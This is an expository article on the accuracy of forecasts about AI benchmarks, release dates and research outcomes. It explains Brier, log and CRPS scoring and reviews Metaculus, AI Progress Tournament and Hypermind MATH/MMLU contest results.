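# Forecasting accuracy on technical questions about machine learning systems

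## What is being forecast and how accuracy is measured

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions, usually numerical, of what AI systems will be able to do or what research on them will find. Many concern the distant future and cannot be checked yet. Others can be checked within months or a few years, such as what score the best system will reach on a test by December, when a company will announce its next model, or which of two methods will do better in an experiment. Since 2019, online platforms, research groups and prize contests have collected these shorter-term forecasts.

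A technical AI question is one about AI capabilities or research that has a checkable answer. Whoever poses the question writes rules in advance for determining the answer. The outcome under those rules is the question's resolution, and a forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the resolution. The same question is much harder to forecast at a horizon of two years than at a horizon of one week.

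### Three kinds of question

Many technical AI questions are about benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and the state of the art is the best result any system has achieved on it by a given date. In the winter of 2024–25, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by 31 December 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 88% and an actual result of 80.9%. The state of the art depends on which results the question's rules count. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported 71.7% for its o3 model. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, did not count that score because they took it to be the best of five attempts at each problem, and their rules accepted only single attempts. Under those rules, the state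 of the art in December 2024 was 62%.

Other questions concern release dates and rankings. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) drew 1,229 forecasters. Their last joint forecast centred on 14 August 2025, and OpenAI announced the model on 7 August. Ranking questions ask whose model will lead a public table at a set time. In the market described in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, the winner is the company with the highest score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built from users' votes, at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2025. Ties go to the company that comes first alphabetically. The rules for a similar market a year later, given in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, also cover the case where the leaderboard's website is down.

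Questions about experiment results are closest to the daily work of researchers. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, give the example of comparing two jailbreaking methods, which get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. The forecaster reads a description of both methods and predicts which will win on more of three benchmarks. Wen and colleagues took the answers from published conference papers and excluded ties. Somebody has often run the experiment already, so the prediction is a forecast only because the forecaster has not seen the result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar set-up, with one benchmark per comparison. Since the forecaster picks a method without giving a probability, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of correct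 picks, which is 50% on average for random guessing.

### The benchmarks and the forecasting bodies

Eight measures of AI capability recur in the questions:

- **MATH**: 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, large language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.
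- **MMLU**: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- **SWE-bench Verified**: 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, all in the programming language Python.
- **RE-Bench**: seven open-ended machine learning engineering problems from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A score of 0 stands for the starting code and 1 for an expert's reference solution, so scores above 1 are possible.
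- **Cybench**: 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions.
- **OSWorld**: 369 everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them, as Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents.
- **FrontierMath**: several hundred original mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days.
- **METR time horizon**: the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, that an AI system completes at a set success rate. It has nothing to do with the horizon of a forecast.

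Three organisations have gathered a large part of the forecasts. Metaculus is an online platform where thousands of people post probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Hypermind is a forecasting company that runs prize contests and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting itself, often by putting the same questions to superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The institute's *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with superforecasters and with the general public.

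### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that some system will score above 90% on a benchmark this year. If one does, the forecaster was right to think this likely, but someone who said 95% was closer. If none does, the forecaster was not necessarily wrong, since the forecast allowed a 20% chance of that. A scoring rule combines the stated probability and the outcome into one number.

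The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)² over n questions, where pᵢ is the probability given to event i and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happened, and 60% and 30% to two that did not, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.09, so the Brier score is about 0.153. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is the usual baseline for a forecaster with no knowledge.

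The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(P)

The 80% forecast gets a log score of ln(0.8) = −0.22 if the event happens and ln(0.2) = −1.61 if it does not, so in this form higher is better. Metaculus rescales the log score into a "Baseline score" of 100 × (log₂P + 1), according to its *Scores FAQ*. A uniform guess gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100, while the 80% forecast gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 on the unscaled log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it does not, whereas the Brier score can never be worse than 1.

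Both rules are "proper". Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper rule as one under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. A rule that gives each forecaster a score equal to the probability they assigned to the true outcome is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a person who thinks a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six does better by saying 5% (an average of 0.80) than by saying 17% (0.72). Waghmare and Ziegel also point out that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

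Platforms also differ in the period over which they score forecasts. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole planned life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero. This is why the community's Baseline score on the GPT-5 question was only 7.0, although its last median was a week off. The average for that question runs from March 2023 to May 2026, nine months after the announcement.

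### Scoring a number

For a benchmark score or a date, a good forecast is a whole distribution: so much probability below 60%, so much below 70%, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the Brier score to this case:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula in effect adds up the Brier scores for a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold ("will the result be at most x?"), so a lower total is better.

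Say a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a benchmark score will be exactly 70 and a 50% chance that it will be exactly 80, and the score is 80. Only the thresholds between 70 and 80 contribute to the CRPS. F is 0.5 there and the right answer is 0, so each threshold contributes 0.25, which over ten points makes a CRPS of 2.5. If the score had been 90, the thresholds from 80 to 90 would each have added 1, for a total of 12.5. If a forecaster names one number with complete certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

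Unlike the log score, the CRPS takes into account how far the forecast probabilities lie from the outcome. *Scoring Rules* gives an example in which two people forecast the number of goals in a football match. Both give the same probability to the actual number, so their log scores are equal. One of them also gives substantial probability to numbers far from it, and so gets a worse CRPS.

The CRPS has no fixed score for an uninformed forecast like the Brier score's 0.25. Metaculus rescales each question's range to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a forecast spread evenly over the whole range scores 0.083 if the result lands in the middle and 0.333 if it lands at either end, so an analyst has to recalculate the baseline for every set of questions.

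### Why scores from different question sets do not compare

Even a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right gets a Brier score above zero, and how far above depends on the questions. Consider a question whose probability is p, and a forecaster who says p. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

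p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

because the two terms share the factor p(1 − p) and what remains adds up to 1. The same reasoning works for the log score.

| Probability of the event | Expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster | Expected Baseline score of a perfect forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | +3 |
| 80% | 0.16 | +28 |
| 90% | 0.09 | +53 |

When an event's true probability is 60%, a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24, close to the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. At 90%, it is 0.09. (For a one-off event such as a model release, the true probability is best read as the probability that the available information supports.) If a person scores 0.20 on AI questions and 0.12 on election questions, we can't tell from the scores alone whether they are worse at forecasting AI or answered more uncertain questions there. Metaculus made this argument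 in defence of its community's 0.207 on AI questions.

An event's true probability has a large effect on the Brier score compared with the forecaster's skill. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, shows that a forecast ten percentage points away from the true probability raises the expected score by only 0.01. Changing the true probability from 10% to 20% raises it by 0.07, even if the forecast matches the true probability both times. In simulations based on medical data, a model that overstated every risk of osteoporosis by ten points had a typical Brier score of 0.064, while a model that gave the true probabilities of smoking had 0.168.

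Two sets of questions can differ in difficulty even if the answer is yes equally often in both. Suppose every question in one set has a probability of 50%, while half the questions in another have a probability of 10% and half 90%. On average, half the events in each set will happen, but a forecaster who knew every probability exactly would expect a Brier score of 0.25 on the first set and 0.09 on the second. Comparing forecasters on identical questions avoids this problem. Where that is impossible, analysts use a difficulty adjustment, which corrects scores so that they can be compared across different sets of questions.

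### Calibration, coverage and percentiles

Forecasts are well calibrated when their probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Hoessly warns that a low Brier score does not prove good calibration, since easy questions can also produce one. Even well-calibrated forecasts may not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the questions in a contest resolve yes, a person who answers 30% to all of them is perfectly calibrated.

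Testing calibration takes more questions than most AI contests have. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 independent events an 80% chance, 16 should happen on average, but any number from 13 to 19 would be unremarkable.

For forecasts of numbers and dates the corresponding check is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. For calibrated 80% intervals it is 80%. The community's last forecast on the GPT-5 announcement put a quarter of the probability before 30 July 2025 and a quarter after 12 September, which makes the time in between a 50% interval. The actual date fell inside it. A forecaster can always raise coverage by stating wider intervals, so it makes sense to look at their width as well. (Metaculus also uses the word "coverage" for something unrelated, the share of a question's life during which a person had a forecast standing.)

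When a result lands at the 95th percentile of a forecast, the forecaster gave only a 5% chance to anything higher. On a benchmark question, this means progress was much faster than expected, but on a release-date question it means progress was much slower, because a higher percentile is a later date. Calibrated forecasters should see a result beyond their 95th percentile on about one question in twenty, so one such result is weak evidence of poor calibration. Several at once are stronger evidence, although benchmark scores tend to rise together and one unusually fast year can push many results into the upper tail.

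### Why the median of many forecasts does well

Most published records concern aggregate forecasts, which combine many forecasts into one, for example by taking their median. Metaculus says its aggregate, a median weighted toward recent forecasts, outperforms most of the people who contribute to it because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often.

Part of the reason is that squaring penalizes large errors disproportionately, so the mean forecast can never have a worse Brier score than the average of the individual scores. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117, while their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The median doesn't have that guarantee, but it is less sensitive to outliers. If the first person had carelessly said 5%, the mean would have dropped to 55% and the median would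 have stayed at 70%.

One of the three forecasters still did better than the group. Someone usually does on a single question, but it is hard to know beforehand who it will be. Pooling also cancels only errors that differ from person to person. If all forecasters start from the same outdated benchmark score, the median will share the resulting error.

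## Metaculus: AI questions against all questions

Metaculus scores its forecasts on elections, epidemics and AI by the same rules, so its record can be used to compare how well people forecast AI and other subjects. The platform has published two aggregates, the median, or community forecast, and a weighted forecast called the "Metaculus Prediction". The weighted forecast gave more influence to people with good records, then pushed the result toward the extremes to correct for systematic human biases. Between 2021 and 2023, several people analysed the accuracy of these aggregates on AI questions. Their results cover questions that resolved by June 2023, most of them before or shortly after ChatGPT appeared.

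### An early count in 2021

In July 2021, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined Metaculus's record on AI questions, using 64 that had resolved. Dillon used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's open period. This excluded the final days, when the answer is often obvious and forecasts are close to 1% or 99%.

Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The community's Brier score on them was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected if its probabilities were right. But those probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and only 11 did. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Dillon thought the true chance was higher, because a year of slow AI progress can cause many questions to resolve "no"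 together.

Of the 41 developments, 11 happened, so a forecast of 27% for every one would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the crowd's 0.203. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but a crowd that was good at telling likely developments from unlikely ones would have beaten 0.196.

On 16 numerical questions, eight results implied faster progress than forecast and eight implied slower progress. But the forecast intervals were far too narrow. Only two results fell inside the forecast's middle 50%, where a calibrated forecaster would expect eight. If the questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 1 in 480 chance of getting two or fewer. The two results inside that range were both for questions about how many papers would appear on a topic in a year, which Dillon thought were easier than most to extrapolate from past figures.

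Date questions were harder to judge because only seven of 41 had resolved. Six of those seven events came earlier than forecast, but questions about events that come early are also the first to resolve. Dillon therefore checked the forecasts for all 41 questions. The community had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis, and two of them had happened (or three, if one disputed question should have resolved). Dillon concluded that there was weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred.

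### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023, Vasco Grilo collected data on 5,335 Metaculus questions to find out how much readers should trust a given forecast. According to the platform's track-record page, the community's mean Brier score was 0.126 for all questions and 0.237 for those in the category "artificial intelligence". Both figures are averages over the whole time the questions were open. Always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25, so Grilo described the community's AI forecasts as close to random.

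Grilo also calculated the scores independently, from forecasts sampled at regular intervals, and got 0.230 for the AI category and 0.151 for all questions. The score for all questions is higher than the official 0.126 mainly because Grilo left out groups of linked questions. The AI score is based on only 33 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1,374 for the whole platform.

In the AI category, 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes. A person who forecast 36.5% on every one of them would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. The weighted forecast scored 0.168, much better than either but worse than its 0.120 across all categories.

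Asked how accuracy changed further from the outcome, Grilo gave the following Brier scores from the track-record page:

| Time before resolution | Community, all questions | Community, AI | Weighted, all questions | Weighted, AI | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.087 | 0.128 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.106 | 0.142 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.109 | 0.119 | 21 |
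| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 13 |

A year ahead, the community's forecasts on AI questions scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The weighted forecast shows no such decline, and its one-year score is a little better on AI questions than on all questions. With 13 questions, that could easily be luck. The rows also cover different questions, because a question that was open for three months has no score at six months. Long-running questions on Metaculus tend to resolve "no" more often, which makes a low score easier to get.

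The gap at resolution is harder to explain by horizon alone. One possible reason is that a question can close to new forecasts long before it resolves, in which case the score "at resolution" is for an old forecast.

Grilo also tested whether any of 17 features went with poor scores on the 33 AI questions. The strongest was excess movement in the forecast. When people update their beliefs rationally, the squared changes in their probability should on average add up to the reduction in their uncertainty, so movement beyond that suggests that they were partly reacting to noise. Excess movement had a correlation of 0.36 with the Brier score (p = 0.04), but with 17 features tested, chance alone would produce about one result of that strength.

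Metaculus (2023) replied on 30 May, objecting mainly to the choice of category. The platform had filed AI questions under four overlapping labels: "Computing: Artificial Intelligence", "Computing: AI", "Computer Science: AI and Machine Learning" and "Series: Forecasting AI Progress". Grilo's headline figure came from only one of them. When Metaculus pooled all four, it had 64 resolved yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and the community's Brier score fell to 0.207.

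If Grilo's 33 questions were all among the 64, the other 31 must have averaged about 0.18. The averages for the 33 and the 64 are both correct, but the difference shows how much an average over a few dozen questions depends on how the questions are categorized. Grilo had noticed this too. The weighted forecast scored 0.149 in the category "AI and machine learning" and 0.168 in "artificial intelligence".

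Metaculus also scored 88 numerical questions, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people. These are its results, with the improvement over an uninformed forecast in brackets:

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community forecast | 0.207 (17%) | 0.096 (44%) |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 (27%) | 0.103 (40%) |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast is 50% on the yes-or-no questions and an even spread over the allowed range on the numerical ones. Metaculus concluded from these scores that people forecast AI better on numerical questions. The raw scores exaggerate the difference, because an uninformed forecast already gets a lower CRPS than Brier score, but the percentages support the same conclusion. However, an even spread is a weak baseline. The writer of a question usually sets the range wide enough to include values that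 nobody expects, and a forecaster can beat the baseline just by ignoring them.

The weighted forecast was more accurate than the community forecast on yes-or-no questions and slightly less accurate on numerical ones. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus who co-wrote the reply, said in the discussion that the weighted forecast's disadvantage was clearer on the log score. The community had been overconfident on the worst numerical questions, and pushing its forecast further toward the extremes increased that overconfidence, which the log score penalizes much more heavily.

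To test whether 0.207 was a bad result, Metaculus assumed that the community's average probability on each of the 64 questions was exactly right and repeatedly simulated random outcomes from those probabilities. Nearly a quarter of the simulated sets had a Brier score worse than 0.207, so a perfectly calibrated crowd could easily have got the community's score on questions this uncertain.

This answers a charge of bad calibration, but Grilo complained that the forecasts contained little information, which can be true of well-calibrated forecasts too. The simulation does not support Metaculus's conclusion that the community was far from chance. The comparison with the baselines is better evidence, and it is much stronger for the numerical questions. When Metaculus resampled its set of 88 questions many times, the community did as badly as the even spread in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

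Most of the gap between AI (0.207) and other subjects (0.126) remained after the reply. Even a forecaster who knew the exact odds would average 0.126 if every event had a probability of about 15% or 85%, and 0.207 if every event had a probability of about 29% or 71%. The gap could therefore come from more uncertain outcomes on AI questions, as Metaculus suspected, or from worse forecasts.

Many of the questions behind these figures were not technical, since the four categories also covered the funding of AI companies, new laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields.

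### The AI Progress Tournament

The tournament shows in more detail how forecasters did on technical questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned it from Metaculus in 2019, with cash prizes, and Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel. The tournament had 111 questions with numerical answers, such as the best score on an image-recognition benchmark on a set date.

In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, Hobbhahn took a first look at 22 questions that had resolved by December 2021. Accuracy and calibration seemed "decent to good" despite some large misses, such as the price of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. Two of three statistical tests were compatible with good calibration. Hobbhahn warned that 22 questions were too few to find weaknesses in particular subjects.

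By June 2023, 69 questions had resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the weighted forecast at the time each question closed to new forecasts. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. If the logarithm is to base 2, the tournament forecasts typically gave the true value about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would, while forecasts across all the numerical questions gave it about 4.5 times as much.

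About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. Mühlbacher pointed out that this can sound less impressive or less bad than it is, depending on what one expects. For the sum of two dice, for example, an even spread gives each of the eleven possible sums a chance of 1 in 11. The sums 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 are each less likely than that and together come up on a third of throws, so a person who knows the exact odds beats the even spread only two times out of three.

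The comparison between 0.701 and 2.17 has a similar weakness, since the log score depends on the range the question's writer chose. Suppose a forecaster spreads all probability evenly between 80 and 90, and the result is 85. If the question allows any answer from 0 to 100, the forecast gives the result ten times as much probability as an even spread across the range would, and earns 3.3 points. If the question allows only 70 to 95, the same forecast earns 1.3 points. Narrower ranges in the tournament could explain part of the gap.

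A few extreme scores also had a large effect. Two questions about GPU performance per dollar scored −8.07 and −5.67, and without them the average would have been 0.93. At the high end, four benchmark questions on which the record moved little or not at all contributed half of the total points.

One of those four was about Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that researchers use to test learning systems. The median forecast for February 2023 was about 1.48 million points, but the best qualifying result was 43,791. The forecast still scored 5.34 because it had a second, narrow peak at the bottom of the question's range, where the result fell. The median score of 0.868 represents a typical question better than the average does.

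#### Too low on benchmarks, too high on the rest

Prieto found no overall bias toward expecting too much or too little progress across the tournament, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the number of papers, and perhaps economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

The table is based on Prieto's data for the individual questions. It divides each forecast into its top quarter, middle half and bottom quarter, where the top quarter represents the fastest progress.

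| Subject | Questions | Results in top quarter | Results in middle half | Results in bottom quarter | Median log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 0.63 |
| Numbers of papers | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1.10 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Economic measures | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 1.70 |

Across all 69 questions, 45% of results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, close to the 50% expected with good calibration. For benchmark questions, only 31% did. Nearly half of the benchmark results fell in the top quarter of the distribution, while none of the 37 other results did.

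Most of the benchmark errors were small in points. COCO tests whether a system can find objects in photographs. For June 2021, the median forecast was 57.4, and half of the probability lay between 57.3 and 57.6. The result was 58.7, which was only 1.3 points above the median but at the 97th percentile of the forecast. The forecasters had expected almost no change, and about a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record. Prieto saw nothing unusual about this improvement on a chart of the previous years. Forecasters made the same mistake on PASCAL-Context, which tests whether systems can label every part of an image. As weeks passed without a new record, they seem to have become too sure that none was coming.

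The state of the art cannot go down, so if forecasters put nearly all their probability on the current record, forecasts like these can only match the outcome or be too low. Some of the apparent pessimism about AI may therefore be overconfidence that nothing will happen within a few months. This does not explain all of it, because the forecasts for COCO in January 2022 allowed for considerable progress and were still too low (a median of 58.9 against a result of 63.3).

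COCO also shows why the log score and the CRPS can rate the same forecasts differently. A narrow forecast that misses by one point gets a terrible log score (−2.61 here) but a good CRPS, because nearly all the probability was close to the result. The 88 numerical questions in Metaculus' reply included the tournament's category, so the two analyses must have shared many questions. Metaculus found that its forecasts clearly beat the baseline on the CRPS, while Prieto found that they beat it narrowly on the log score.

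The misses on computing power had clearer causes. For January 2022, the median forecast was 68.8 points of graphics performance per dollar, almost three times the actual 23.2. Pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven GPU prices up. Prieto thought both causes were temporary and that the misses were therefore weak evidence of a lasting bias.

Forecasters expected the number of papers to keep growing exponentially. They predicted about 9,600 preprints on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, and researchers posted 8,066. How much such counts reflect progress in AI is debatable. Prieto noted that over periods of about six months, they may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. The link to AI progress is also debatable for the questions about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical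 simulations and do little AI work.

The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant in Prieto's regression (p < 0.01), although the contrast with economic measures was less certain in a second test. The true uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests because the 32 benchmark questions were not independent. They covered 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates, and a single strong paper could affect several answers.

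#### Horizon and crowd size

Prieto found no relation between the log score and the time from a question's close to its resolution, although one would expect forecasts to get worse at longer horizons. The estimated effect lay between −0.002 and +0.002 points per day. Over a year, that range allows a change of up to 0.73 points in either direction, which is more than the average score. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, but also with one large enough to eliminate the forecasters' whole advantage over an even spread.

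Errors grew for later resolution dates in at least one subject, the number of papers. The median forecast was typically off by about 4% for questions resolving in June 2021, 12% for January 2022 and 20% for February 2023. A log score can stay level even as errors grow, because forecasters state wider intervals for distant dates and are penalized less for a miss.

The number of forecasters made no measurable difference to accuracy either. Each question had between about 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suspected that adding more makes little difference once a question has that many. In an earlier study of Metaculus questions on all subjects, Dillon estimated that doubling the number of forecasters lowers the Brier score by 0.012. That estimate may overstate the effect, because popular questions gain forecasters over time and later forecasters also have more information.

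#### Mühlbacher's objection and the earlier tournament

Mühlbacher mainly criticized the comparison with 2.17. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. A score taken at closing time therefore measured a long-range forecast in the tournament, but often a short-range one elsewhere. Mühlbacher suggested averaging the scores over the time each question was open, and expected this to change the numbers but not the overall conclusion.

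The closing dates fit this description, since 32 of the 69 questions closed more than a year before resolution and none closed less than 120 days before. Prieto accepted that this was an important caveat if other questions typically resolve soon after closing. The problem remains even though there was no horizon effect within the tournament, because the tournament had no questions with horizons of days or weeks for comparison.

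Metaculus had also run a smaller AI tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, on a separate part of its site. The participants were leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average log score was 1.766 on 11 numerical questions, well above the later tournament's 0.701 and not far below the 2.17 for the whole platform. On 23 yes-or-no questions, their average log score was 0.246. Prieto found no bias toward predicting fast or slow progress, and very weak evidence that their probabilities on the yes-or-no questions were too cautious.

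The better score doesn't necessarily mean the forecasters were better, because with only 11 questions, a couple of bad surprises would have changed the result. If the participants had also answered the two GPU questions and scored the same on them as the later tournament did, their average would have dropped from 1.77 to 0.44.

### The record since 2023

Mühlbacher also asked whether the bias on benchmarks would last. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but thought they had probably learned from this. In response, Metaculus opened a question on the bias. Participants had to forecast where future benchmark results would fall, on average, within the community's forecasts. An average of 0.5 would mean no bias, and a higher average would mean that the community had again underestimated progress.

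Later benchmark forecasts by other groups were not consistently biased in that direction. Epoch AI found that most of the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey of end-of-2025 scores were close to the results, though the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. *AI forecasting two years in* compares Metaculus users' forecasts of the June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU with the actual scores.

Metaculus kept adding questions of this type. In March 2024, as christian announced in *AI Benchmarks Series* (2024), it opened a set on how well the best models of 2025 would do on tests such as GPQA (difficult science questions) and GAIA (tasks for AI assistants). Some questions asked whether AI agents would be able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

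Metaculus turned its own research to AI systems as forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* brings together 11 Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026. They cover how AI systems forecast events of every kind and how they compare with professional human forecasters, who have stayed ahead so far. The analyses do not give separate scores for questions about AI.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, about 70% of questions on the platform's main feed resolve no. A forecaster who gave every yes-or-no question there a 30% chance would score about 0.21, which is a more demanding baseline than 0.25. The community's older score of 0.207 on AI questions is close to this, but yes was somewhat more common in the category Grilo examined, where the corresponding baseline was 0.232.

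Metaculus also reports a "peer score", which compares each participant with everyone else who answered the same question, with zero as the average. The community forecast averages 14.8 over all subjects and has ranked among the top ten on the site in every two-year period since 2016. Peer scores help identify good forecasters, but they are less useful for finding subjects that people forecast badly. For example, if everyone gives a 5% chance to an AI breakthrough and it happens, everyone gets a peer score of zero.

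## The MATH and MMLU forecasting contest, 2021 to 2025

Most of the benchmark forecasts in the Metaculus tournament missed by only a few points, but the errors were much larger in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned from Hypermind in August 2021. Forecasters competed for prizes by predicting how well AI systems would do on MATH, MMLU and two vision benchmarks in each of the next four years. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts and reasoning so he could later check each step of the reasoning as well as the final numbers.

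### The questions

The forecasters predicted the state of the art on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in short videos, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a system classifies correctly after an adversary has altered them slightly to fool it.

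Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, with more of the money going to the later years. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, so the average payout was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per yearly question. Anyone could sign up, although some commentators have called the participants superforecasters.

A result counted if it appeared in a paper or in an official announcement by a company's lab, even if the model stayed private. For MATH, developers could train a model on anything except the test problems. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* quotes a stricter rule for MMLU, that eligible models "must not have been specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset".

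When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The median forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast hard to believe, and wrote that the top of his own range might not have reached 50%.

### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
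| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

In 2022, the MATH score came within two points of the forecast for 2025. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the forecasters had considered any score above 20% that year extremely unlikely.

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the results for the other two questions were inside them. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see two or more results outside such intervals about 5% of the time. The true chance is higher because scores on MATH and MMLU tend to rise together.

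The size of the rise that the forecasters expected on MMLU depends on the starting score. Planned Obsolescence starts from 44%, the score of GPT-3 without fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). But Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, listed an October 2020 score of 48.9% for another model, UnifiedQA. From that score, the forecasters expected a rise of about 8 points, and the actual rise was 18.6 points.

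Steinhardt found it worrying that robustness was the only benchmark to fall short of its forecast, since it suggested that safety was progressing more slowly than capabilities. This is weak evidence, because it rests on a single miss of 3.8 points that was within the forecasters' interval.

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It produced many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. This majority vote added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added only 7. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MATH, they warned that accuracy rose slowly with model size and that large gains would need better methods. They were right, but those methods arrived within 16 months.

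### Did the forecasters have an excuse?

Google published Minerva's score on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the questions resolved. Steinhardt wrote that this was a coincidence. If the paper had come out a day later, the MATH record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters expected only 21% for June 2023, so a delay would have moved the large error to the next year's question. The timing did not affect the MMLU result of 67.5%, which came from Chinchilla, a model DeepMind had announced in March.

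The small prizes may have discouraged effort, and the participants may have lacked skill at this kind of question. Hypermind's interface also limited the shapes of the distributions that people could enter and, on some questions, how wide they could be. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's review of the second round, recalled that the interface displayed the current scores and suspected that this pulled uninformed forecasts downward.

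Eli Lifland, who ranked ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard in 2022, took part in the contest and published his forecasts. The width limit bothered him when he made his MMLU forecast, and he later gave a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without it. On MATH, he had not used all the width available. He would have given more weight to high scores if the interface had let him combine several distributions, but he was 90% sure that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. The interface might therefore explain the error in the MMLU forecasts, but it can't explain a miss of nearly 38 points on MATH.

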